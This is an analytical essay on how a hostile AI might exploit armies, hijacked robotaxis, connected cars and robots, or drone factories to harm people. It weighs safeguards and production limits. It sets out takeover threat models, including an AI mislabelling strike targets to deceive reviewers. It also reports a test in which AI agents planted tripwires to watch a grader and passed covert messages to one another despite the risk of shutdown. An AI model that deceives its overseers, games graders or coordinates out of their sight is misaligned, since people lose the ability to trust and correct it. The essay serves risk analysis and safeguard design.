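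The plotters in that study are human, but the argument also applies to a hostile AI, which needs cooperation at least as much as they do. A secret loyalty and an unintended goal would look alike to an army testing a model, because a model with either one behaves well until it has a reason not to.

Running the same model on many robots makes the problem worse. Suppose an illegal order goes to 100 human crews, each with only a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. If the crews decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. A hundred robots running the same model might all make the same decision. Scharre's account of command suggests that software could also make intermediate officers unnecessary, each of whom might have questioned the order. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because no human can direct 10,000 soldiers personally,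 but software could direct 10,000 drones at once.

But human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and few people there tried to stop them. In principle, developers could train a robot to refuse such orders every time, and Davidson and colleagues want military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position that a supplier must not restrict lawful uses. A rule against obeying illegal orders would be compatible with an "any lawful use" clause, but the model would have to judge what is legal, and commanders may not welcome a machine that questions their orders. The rule would also give no protection if the model's own goals were the problem.

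A hostile AI that wanted to use today's forces would have to get soldiers to cooperate. People still fly most attack drones, and even autonomous ones need crews to prepare and launch them.

### Orders that look genuine

Soldiers refuse orders that they recognize as wrong, so an AI could try to deceive them by making a wrong order look normal. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many captured Russian soldiers said their commanders had told them they were going on an exercise. An AI that wrote the briefings could tell the same lie.

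A crude forgery would probably fail. In March 2022 hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell his troops to surrender. Zelenskyy quickly denied it, and there is no sign that any units obeyed. Soldiers who receive a shocking order can call headquarters, ask another unit or wait.

In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did not report an attack because he reasoned that a real one would involve many more missiles. He caught the error because it was implausible. A capable AI could avoid implausible claims and might instead mislabel one building among hundreds, or leave out the report that civilians had moved in.

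Reviewers would have to catch such changes, and they may have little time. According to Rickli, American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, one person checking every target around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each, while fifty people each working 12 hours a day would have had 36 minutes. The number of strikes alone therefore doesn't show that the reviews were careless. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asked what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement and don't merely provide "a rubber stamp". More time helps only if the reviewer can see evidence that hasn't passed through the same AI.

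Invented figures can illustrate the scale. If an army attacked 1,000 targets a day, an AI falsified 2 percent of them, and each false strike killed five civilians, 2,000 people would die in 20 days without the AI controlling a single drone. To go much further, the AI would have to keep the army's trust while survivors, journalists and the army's own investigators looked into the deaths. Armies make terrible mistakes in every war, so officials might blame the first strikes on human error, but a pattern would be harder to explain that way.

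An AI could also try to make two armies fight each other, which might kill far more people. It would need to deceive political leaders as well as soldiers, and the leaders have other sources of information. But military warning systems can be unreliable without any hostile intent. Scharre describes a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack. KGB officers had an incentive to submit reports, so they filled it with worthless ones. Scharre says nobody can properly test such a system because there are no examples of the event it is meant to predict.

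### Simulated wars and one that never took place

In 2023 many news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The story came from a talk in London by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence sites, and it killed the operator because he sometimes told it not to attack. After its trainers penalized killing him, it destroyed the tower that carried his messages.

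No such simulation took place. Hamilton soon said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such test. The story illustrates a real concern in AI research, that a badly chosen reward could turn a machine against its controllers, but it is not evidence that a military AI has done so.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries, with a copy of the same model running each one. On each of 14 simulated days, the models chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. All five escalated conflicts at least some of the time, often in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare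 and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

Newer models were no more peaceful in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered.

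These results are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made broadly similar decisions, though the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended little on the people they were supposed to represent, and hardly changed when the researchers described every member of a team as a pacifist.

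The simulations' results apply only partly to real command software. They give some reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, since an army might ask for similar advice. But the models were playing national leaders in a text game where nobody could die, and escalation is a normal move in such a game. The researchers also gave them complete authority over a country, while the Pentagon says humans make the final decisions. Most importantly, a model that recommends a nuclear strike because it misreads a crisis is dangerous but not hostile, since it is not trying to deceive the people it advises.

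Evidence about deception comes from another setting, OpenAI security tests in which AI agents formed a "collective". According to Csernatoni, agents planted hidden tripwires to observe what they took to be a grader and passed the results to other agents, although they understood that this could get them shut down. One agent reasoned that the sacrifice was "rational" because it might have almost nothing left to gain for itself. Csernatoni cautions against interpreting this as loyalty or fear of death, since the agents were looking for ways to get a good score.

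The incident is relevant to an army that plans to use AI agents to check one another. If the agents can exchange messages without people noticing, several copies may give little more protection than one, and shutting down a single copy may not end the behaviour. The agents in the incident were experimental, worked on computer security problems, had no weapons and gave no orders to soldiers. An army could also restrict its agents' communications far more tightly. But OpenAI took about two months to understand what the messages meant, and a military headquarters in wartime would probably have less time to investigate.

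## Could civilian robots, delivery drones and self-driving cars be turned on people?

Taxi companies keep self-driving cars charged, connected and moving among pedestrians all day, so a hostile AI that hijacked them would need no crew to prepare them, unlike military drones stored with their batteries out. But civilian machines carry no weapons, and most are too slow, too weak or too firmly bolted down to hurt many people. With the machines that exist in late 2026, a very bad case might involve thousands of direct deaths, nearly all of them caused by cars. Disruption would be much easier to cause, and faults have already caused it.

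### How many machines are there?

Four companies dominated commercial robotaxi services in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles*: Waymo in the United States, and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai in China. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, according to its quarterly results (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). WeRide's fleet had passed 1,800 by the end of July, according to a Chinese business report (Huxiu, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？*, 2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 in Wuhan alone in the spring (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

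That adds up to about 9,600 cars. The counts come from different months and leave out smaller companies and Baidu's cars in other cities, so the world total is probably somewhat above 10,000. In June, Waymo sold more than 500,000 trips a week with 3,500 cars, or about 20 trips per car per day, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). The cars are concentrated in a few places, with more than 2,600 of Waymo's in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

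Connected cars, which are ordinary cars with their own mobile data link, are far more common. Many makers use the link to send software updates. Market forecasts from the early 2020s put their number at about 400 million by 2025. Nearly all need a human driver, but software can brake, accelerate or steer many of them.

Delivery-drone companies usually publish how many parcels they have delivered, not how many aircraft they own. Zipline, one of the largest, passed a million deliveries in 2024. One drone can make many deliveries a day, so the world's fleet is probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands. By comparison, Ukraine used about 6,600 drones a day in 2025.

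Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. Humanoids are much rarer. The market research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, and its rival IDC estimated about 18,000, so the total in use is probably in the tens of thousands. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) described a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids in the headlines.

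Most robots outside factories do one simple job. Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026). Consumers bought close to 20 million robots in 2024, mainly for chores such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025). These totals each cover a single year's sales, and nobody knows how many older robots still work.

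| Machine | Movement and strength | Running time | Location | Remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Fast and heavy, but confined to roads | Several hours | Mapped areas of certain cities | The operator can usually stop it while the link works |
| Connected car | Fast and heavy; usually needs a driver | Several hours | Almost everywhere | Depends on the maker |
| Delivery drone | Fast, but usually light | Often under an hour | Near a delivery base | The operator can usually land or recall it |
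| Industrial robot | Often very strong, but usually fixed in place | Unlimited on mains power | Factories, often behind barriers | Varies; workers have emergency stops nearby |
| Humanoid | Slow, with limited strength | A few hours | Mostly factories, laboratories and demonstrations | Depends on the maker |
| Household robot | Slow and weak | An hour or two | Homes and gardens | Depends on the maker; the owner can pick most of them up |

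Only cars are fast, heavy and numerous at once. Factory robots are strong enough to kill, but a worker can escape one by stepping out of its reach.

### Break-ins so far

In 2015 two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on an American highway. The journalist had agreed to the demonstration and was not hurt. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. In 2024 another group showed that it could locate, unlock and start millions of Kia cars, but not steer them. Kia also fixed that flaw.

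In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers. In 2025 researchers reported that an attacker could take full control of several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree, and that the attack could spread from one robot to another.

There is no confirmed public case of anyone killing a person by hacking a car or a robot. One flaw can affect more than a million machines, but no public case shows that anyone could control that many at once. The Jeep researchers controlled one car, and the recall covered every vehicle that might have had the same flaw.

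### What a software update could and couldn't change

RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker, because whoever controls a robot's software can make it do anything its body allows. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an "insider threat", the security term for an employee who turns against their organization, because people have already let the robot into their homes, streets and workplaces. They also note that robots and AI users each vastly outnumber the federal officials and soldiers who would have to protect Americans from an attack.

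A robot's body limits the harm an attacker can do with it, since a software update can't give a vacuum cleaner arms. Vermeer and colleagues therefore distinguish specialized robots, built for one task, from general-purpose robots such as humanoids, which could do many. An attacker who takes over a specialized robot couldn't use it for most kinds of harm. The researchers also think a robot would be less useful to a hostile AGI if it lacked the computing power to run a large AI model on board. The AI could still steer it from a data center, but people could stop the robot by cutting the connection.

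By this standard, most of the millions of robots in use today are poor weapons. Only tens of thousands are humanoids, and many of those lack the mobility, dexterity and computing power of the robots in RAND's worst cases.

The distinction between specialized and general-purpose robots is less useful for predicting deaths. A general-purpose robot gives an attacker more options, but a self-driving car, which only drives, is probably the most lethal civilian robot in wide use because it weighs a ton or two and can hit people at highway speed.

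### How well can AI models operate robots?

In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed more of the tasks and took about half as long, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, couldn't do the work alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

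A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, later did most of the tasks without human help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports three trials in which a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes.

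Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it didn't correct its aim well enough to get it there. People fetched the ball quite easily with a hand controller, because they could see it drift and adjust. The two human teams had also failed to write a program that fetched the ball. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to write one, and Ilie and colleagues think current models very likely could too, with more time and better supporting software. The test didn't cover the hardest parts of robot control, such as working out how to move each joint.

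Language models also struggled in Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs in which the models directed a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. Several generations of models have appeared since, and the improvement in Project Fetch suggests that today's models would do better.

Opus 4.7 quickly learned to use an unfamiliar robot. The variety of machines slows human hackers, but it might hardly slow a hostile AI that can learn the basics of a new robot in ten minutes. However, a researcher gave Opus 4.7 the connection, and no owner was trying to regain control of the robot. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could break into a robot or would want to hurt anyone with it.

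### How many people could hijacked machines kill?

A robotaxi's own software steers it around pedestrians. Using the car to kill deliberately would be much harder than making it stop, because a hijacker would have to defeat that software and keep control while the operator tried to stop the car.

Suppose an AI took control of all 4,000 of Waymo's cars at once, and each car killed one person before somebody stopped it. The attack would kill 4,000 people, more than died on September 11, 2001. If only one car in ten succeeded, the attack would kill 400. One death per car could also be too low an estimate. In 2016 a man driving a heavy truck killed 86 people in Nice. Driverless trucks exist but are still rare.

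Connected cars could cause more deaths because there are so many of them. As an invented example, suppose an AI could interfere with the driving of 10 million cars from one maker. If 5 percent were on the road at that moment, it would affect 500,000 cars, and if one in a hundred of those crashed and killed one person, 5,000 people would die. Ordinary road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly 3,300 a day, so the attack would kill about as many people as road accidents normally do in a day and a half.

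An attack using hijacked cars would be hard to repeat, because after the first hours governments would tell people to leave their cars parked, and most would readily do so. An AI with access to several carmakers' systems might kill tens of thousands of people on the first day, but it would first need to carry out several break-ins far larger than any on record and keep them all undetected until the attack.

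Delivery drones and humanoid robots would add little to the danger. It takes an estimated 4 to 40 armed drones to kill one soldier in Ukraine, and an unarmed delivery drone could kill only by the force of its impact. Humanoids could hurt people who were asleep, ill or unable to run, which is a good reason to be careful about using robots in nursing homes. But there are too few humanoids to kill on a large scale, and most would need recharging within hours.

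### Stopped cars

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at almost the same time in Wuhan. Some blocked overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers waited up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Police reported no injuries and blamed a suspected system failure, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

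Nobody has suggested that this was an attack. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central computers. The driving software may have worked. One passenger told Wang that customer service didn't answer his calls, and that after half an hour a recorded message in the car mentioned a "network issue".

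A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, and some of the 800 to 1,000 Waymo cars in the city blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves. Waymo has since changed its software.

An attacker could block roads just by making cars stop, perhaps mainly by triggering a safety feature that halts a car when something goes wrong. In Wuhan, about a tenth of the local fleet stopped and stranded passengers for hours. If connected cars from a large maker stopped in traffic, they could block roads across a country. Some people would die because ambulances and fire engines came late. A hostile AI might also use the blockage to delay the response to a different attack.

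The effect wouldn't last long by itself. Tow trucks can clear a road, and Baidu's service was running again within a day. China suspended new permits for self-driving cars a few weeks after the Wuhan failure, which stopped the companies from adding vehicles. The United States still had no federal safety law for such cars in May. Regulators who react after an accident can keep a weak system from growing, but a hostile AI with hidden access would have reason to avoid causing accidents until it was ready.

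### An exercise with rogue agents

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on a response. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

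At the start of the story, a large cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, investigators find that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

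The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States couldn't mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a hostile AI could gain time by making its attack look like the work of a foreign state.

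The participants also wanted to switch off the dangerous machines, but they weren't sure which systems were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies run most of these machines, and foreign companies make many of them. Some participants proposed physical off switches, since an intruder might disable a switch that existed only in software. Others worried about security and civil rights if the government could turn off so many products. The participants agreed on some steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting critical infrastructure.

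Many participants thought that by the second half of the exercise it might be almost impossible to respond effectively. This is weak evidence about the real danger, because the exercise tested people's decisions, and the organizers had decided in advance that the attack would succeed and the agents would spread everywhere. Vermeer also worked on both RAND studies, so they aren't independent warnings. The exercise is better evidence about how prepared governments are, because people with experience running a government looked for a plan to shut down hijacked machines and concluded that the United States had not developed one.

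### Safeguards and what they cost

Vermeer and colleagues propose that makers design robots to fail safely, regulators set security standards, and governments use liability rules or bans for the greatest risks. They suggest nine possible rules, some of which look fairly cheap to implement. A gardening robot doesn't need to move fast, and a robot that helps elderly people doesn't need a grip that could injure them. Robots could also broadcast their location and status, obey signals to keep away from certain places, and have a safe way to shut down. A failing drone, for example, should give priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding important infrastructure.

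Another rule would allow software updates only while a robot was stationary and physically connected to an authorized charging station. Robotaxi operators might manage this easily because their cars already return to depots to charge. The rule would be a bigger burden for private cars if their makers had to give up wireless updates, and it could delay urgent repairs. It also wouldn't help if the attacker had already altered the official update.

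RAND would also block unauthorized wireless signals to robots and require an encrypted link through which people could take over a robot in trouble. The link would let an operator stop a hijacked car, but it would also be a target for attackers. The Wuhan failure illustrates another problem. A car that depends on its operator's computers can end up stuck in the middle of the road if it loses the connection, but one that keeps driving without a connection is harder to stop if someone has tampered with it. Zhu said a car in trouble should be able to pull over by itself.

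The most expensive proposals restrict AI itself. One would ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots and leave the job to narrower programs. Another would stop an AGI from writing or installing control software unless a human directly authorized and supervised it. In Project Fetch, Claude wrote programs for the robot dog from a laptop and was never part of the robot, so the first ban might need the second. A human approved Claude's commands, so the experiment might have complied with the second ban. Constant supervision would be expensive for companies that want robots to teach themselves new jobs.

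Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and they found few restrictions, if any, that would reduce the risk without hurting the economy. They suggest that makers include only the abilities a task requires and justify any extra ones. A warehouse could follow that principle easily, but a household might prefer one robot that cooks, cleans and carries to three that each do one thing.

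Bans would also be hard to enforce. Makers could follow the wording of a rule while evading its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. Companies that obeyed might lose sales to foreign competitors that didn't. RAND is particularly concerned about China, which installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR, and has many of the leading humanoid makers. The paper recommends setting the rules while robot designs are still easy and cheap to change.

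## Could an AI build its own drone force?

A hostile AI that ran a large country's arms industry could probably build millions of drones a year, because people already do. Ukraine expects to make about 10 million in 2026, with human workers and many imported parts. An AI without a state's support would find this much harder, since it would need parts, explosives and labour from people who might ask how they would be used.

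### What the factories make

News reports often mix up four quantities. Capacity is what factories could make if somebody paid for it, contracts are orders, output is what factories actually make, and deliveries are what an army has received. These quantities can differ widely. Britain promised Ukraine 120,000 drones for 2026 but had delivered just over 25,000 by September 8, according to ForUA's *Велика Британія передала Україні 25 тисяч дронів* (2026).

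*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) adds to the confusion, because the press release it describes was about purchases rather than production. The ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high. According to a Ukrainian news summary of the release, the delivery figure covers FPV drones, and FPV contracts in 2026 were already 54 percent above the total for 2025.

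The best official figure for drone output comes from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who said in June that Ukraine would make about 10 million drones in 2026 and could make twice as many (Kostenko, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). In July he set a target of 20 million a year, with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ukraine's government has also claimed that it could pass 30 million within years if its allies paid (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*).

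Leaders asking for money have a reason to quote high capacity, so the larger numbers are open to some doubt. The figure of 10 million is at least consistent with an estimate by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament. In RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), he put FPV output at 8 to 9 million in 2026, not counting bombers, winged drones and interceptors.

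Long-range drones are much scarcer. In August, Zelenskyy set a goal of using 1,000 a day for strikes on Russia, compared with an average of 300. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) describes both numbers as production figures, but the Zelenskyy quotes it includes are about strikes. At 300 a day, Ukraine would launch about 110,000 a year.

Most of the figures for Russia come from Ukraine, which is at war with it. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine. 24 Kanal's *Росія може застосувати проти України 20 мільйонів дронів у 2027 році* (2026) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the European Union's defence commissioner, cited a Ukrainian estimate that Russia would use about 10 million drones of all kinds in 2026 and up to 20 million in 2027.

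China publishes no total for military drones, though its companies make most of the world's civilian ones. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia each made roughly 4 million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was then buying about 50,000 a year and wanted to buy a million within two or three years.

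| Country and class | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones | About 10 million in 2026 | Expected output |
| Ukraine, all drones | About 20 million a year | Claimed capacity, if someone pays |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | 8 to 9 million in 2026 | One soldier's estimate of output |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | 54 percent more than in all of 2025 | Contracts, by October 2026 |
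| Ukraine, FPV drones | Almost 3.7 times the 2025 level | Deliveries, by October 2026 |
| Ukraine, long-range drones | About 110,000 a year | Probably launches, at the August 2026 rate |
| Russia, FPV drones | 7.3 million in 2026 | Planned output, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Russia, large drones | 130,000 a year | Official target |
| China, all drones | More than 8 million a year | American estimate of capacity in 2025 |
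| United States, Army drones | About 50,000 a year | Purchases in 2025 |

The American number is small because the United States had not yet tried to buy cheap drones in bulk.

### How Ukraine grew so fast

At the end of 2023, Zelenskyy promised that Ukraine would produce a million drones in 2024, and many people doubted him. Ukrainian officials later put that year's output at about 2.2 million. Growth from 2.2 million to 10 million in two years means output doubled about every 11 months.

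Ukraine built its small drones from parts that factories already made for hobby aircraft, phones and electric bicycles. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that Ukrainian FPV production started in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million drones a year without traditional factories. A workshop needs little more than benches, hand tools and trained people, so hundreds could open at once, and a Russian missile that destroyed one reduced total output only slightly.

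The state then provided customers and money. In 2023 it removed import taxes on drone parts and let manufacturers keep larger profits on military orders. Its current defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, says predictable contracts let manufacturers plan production and order parts in advance. Soldiers tested the drones, and a unit that lost some to a new Russian jammer could tell the workshop within days. Units also earn points for confirmed hits, which direct money towards the models that work.

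Money still limits output. In September 2026 Ukraine told its allies that it critically needed extra drone funding, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *36th Ramstein-format meeting* (2026). Yet Powers reported that in October, 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year remained unused. Governments take time to approve payments and sign contracts, even when money is available.

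An AI might do some of this better, such as forecasting demand, placing orders and redesigning a drone overnight. It might have more trouble replacing the soldiers' reports, because until it attacked somebody, it would learn much less about how its drones performed against real defences.

### What would run short?

Denain and Rivière name propellers, and possibly chips, as the parts most likely to limit drone production eventually, though they think propeller makers could expand quite easily. Ordinary electronics would not run short first. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, according to Denain and Rivière, so 10 million drones with one camera each would need about 0.14 percent of them. If each drone used a fifth of a kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, 10 million drones would need 2 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.1 percent of the 2 billion that factories produce each year.

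These comparisons use world totals, which makes parts look easier to get than they are. A drone maker needs a particular kind of battery cell or motor, from a supplier that will sell to it, by a certain date. Autonomous drones also need more computing power than remote-controlled ones, and a few companies dominate the market for suitable chips.

Explosives depend on a different industry, which can't grow out of workshops. Russia's reported plan for 2026 includes 7.8 million drone warheads alongside the 7.3 million FPV drones. Western countries have struggled to expand this kind of production. According to Denain and Rivière, American and European output of artillery shells hardly grew until the war in Ukraine created demand, then grew about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024 the US Army ordered the country's first new TNT plant in decades, which it expected to have in about 2028.

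The need for human workers is another limit. Assembly workers can learn the job in weeks, but engineers who can find out why a batch of drones keeps crashing take much longer to train. An AI could help most with this engineering work, as AI already helps small teams write drone software. Workers would still have to test the drones, pack them and drive them to the launch crews. An army at war has a transport system for this, and Ukraine's operates close to its factories. A force meant to attack people across a continent would need a far larger system.

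### Chinese parts

Both sides in Ukraine build their small drones largely from Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards, or from Chinese materials. Bondar found that the chips in Russia's more advanced drones more often come from American companies. Each side therefore depends on at least one country that wants to limit what it can get.

China began to require export licences for some drones and parts in 2023 and widened the rules in 2024. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which lost its battery supplier as a result and rationed customers to one battery per drone for months. In 2025 Zelenskyy said China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still get them. China denied favouring either side.

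These controls caused delays and higher prices, but Ukraine's output more than quadrupled while they were in force. Parts with civilian uses are hard for any government to control, and Ukrainian companies started making more of their own. Stricter controls might still work, because China never tried to stop the whole trade, which earns its companies a lot of money. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop production within weeks, and drone motors use the same kind of magnet.

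China comes closer than any other country to making the whole drone. Beijing could therefore cut off parts to a hostile AI outside China, which would be vulnerable at least until it had built up stocks or developed other suppliers. An AI that ran Chinese industry would have the suppliers at home.

### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make the whole physical economy grow far faster. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories make a copy of themselves about once a year. In the last stage, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

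The argument is mainly about labour. A company that doubles its factories today still has to find twice as many workers. A robot economy can manufacture its workers along with its machines, so it can use each year's output to increase the next year's.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure with a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and from records of the equipment each industry owned. He then added the robots and chips that would replace human workers. He calculated that if this system put everything it made back into more capacity, it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months.

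Binder regards this as conservative because it assumes production methods that companies designed for human workers. It is also generous in ignoring the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out. Both arguments also assume an AI that can do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to do the physical work. In Project Fetch, by comparison, a 2026 model could push a beach ball towards its destination but not get it there.

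The robot economy is starting from very low production. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, in line with the market researchers' figures. Output had been doubling every six months, but they distrust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. The current supply of precision gears for the joints would limit world production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

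In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year. That is above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible, and the scenario reaches that rate two years sooner. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Denain and Rivière assume human managers, while *AI 2027* assumes superintelligent ones.

If 10 million capable robots existed at the end of 2030 and the AI wanted about 5 billion, roughly the number of working-age people in the world, the number of robots would have to double nine times (10 million × 2⁹ = 5.12 billion). That would take nine years at one doubling a year, or 18 years at one every two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as the technology improves. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, all nine would take about 4.3 years. If each robot did the work of four people,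 seven doublings would be enough to match the work of 5 billion people.

The timeline depends mostly on whether the number of robots really doubles every year and whether that doubling time shrinks. The starting number matters less, because the AI would need only three or four more doublings if it started with 1 million robots.

### Mines, power stations and factories

Factories are the easiest part to speed up. According to Denain and Rivière, a new car plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could convert existing car plants in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require the floor space of about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 builders, and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. China or the United States could manage this with a small part of its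 workforce.

The Second World War provides some evidence that production can grow quickly. American fighter plane production had been growing by 25 percent a year, and after mobilization it grew 2.8-fold a year. But the United States did this by converting existing car factories. Creating a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing took four years, even with unlimited political backing.

Binder expects electricity generation to grow more slowly, with the first doubling taking about four years and the next about two. China, which built power stations faster than any other large country, took roughly 13 years to double its generation to the 2024 level. Binder's first doubling would therefore have to be about three times as fast as China's, and it would have to start before there are many robots to do the building.

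Mines seem to take even longer. S&P Global, a business data company, found that 127 recent mines took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production. Much of that time was spent on exploration, permits and raising money, all of which an AI with a state's powers could shorten. Binder also points out that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even very expensive minerals would hardly slow overall growth. But this addresses the problem of cost better than the problem of time. A factory can't buy metal from a mine that hasn't been dug, although in the early years it could outbid other users for the existing supply.

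Binder thinks the economy as a whole would take several years to double the first time, because today's economy is set up to make consumer goods and has few machines for making robots. He expects yearly doubling only later, so a forecast that assumed it from the first day would be several years ahead of his.

Ukraine's drone industry has already grown as fast as these forecasts predict, doubling about every 11 months. But only the last step, assembly, had to double. The extra orders barely affected the factories that make batteries, motors and chips, and the mines and power stations that supply those factories didn't have to grow at all. Fast growth in drone assembly is therefore poor evidence for an industrial explosion, in which everything has to double together.

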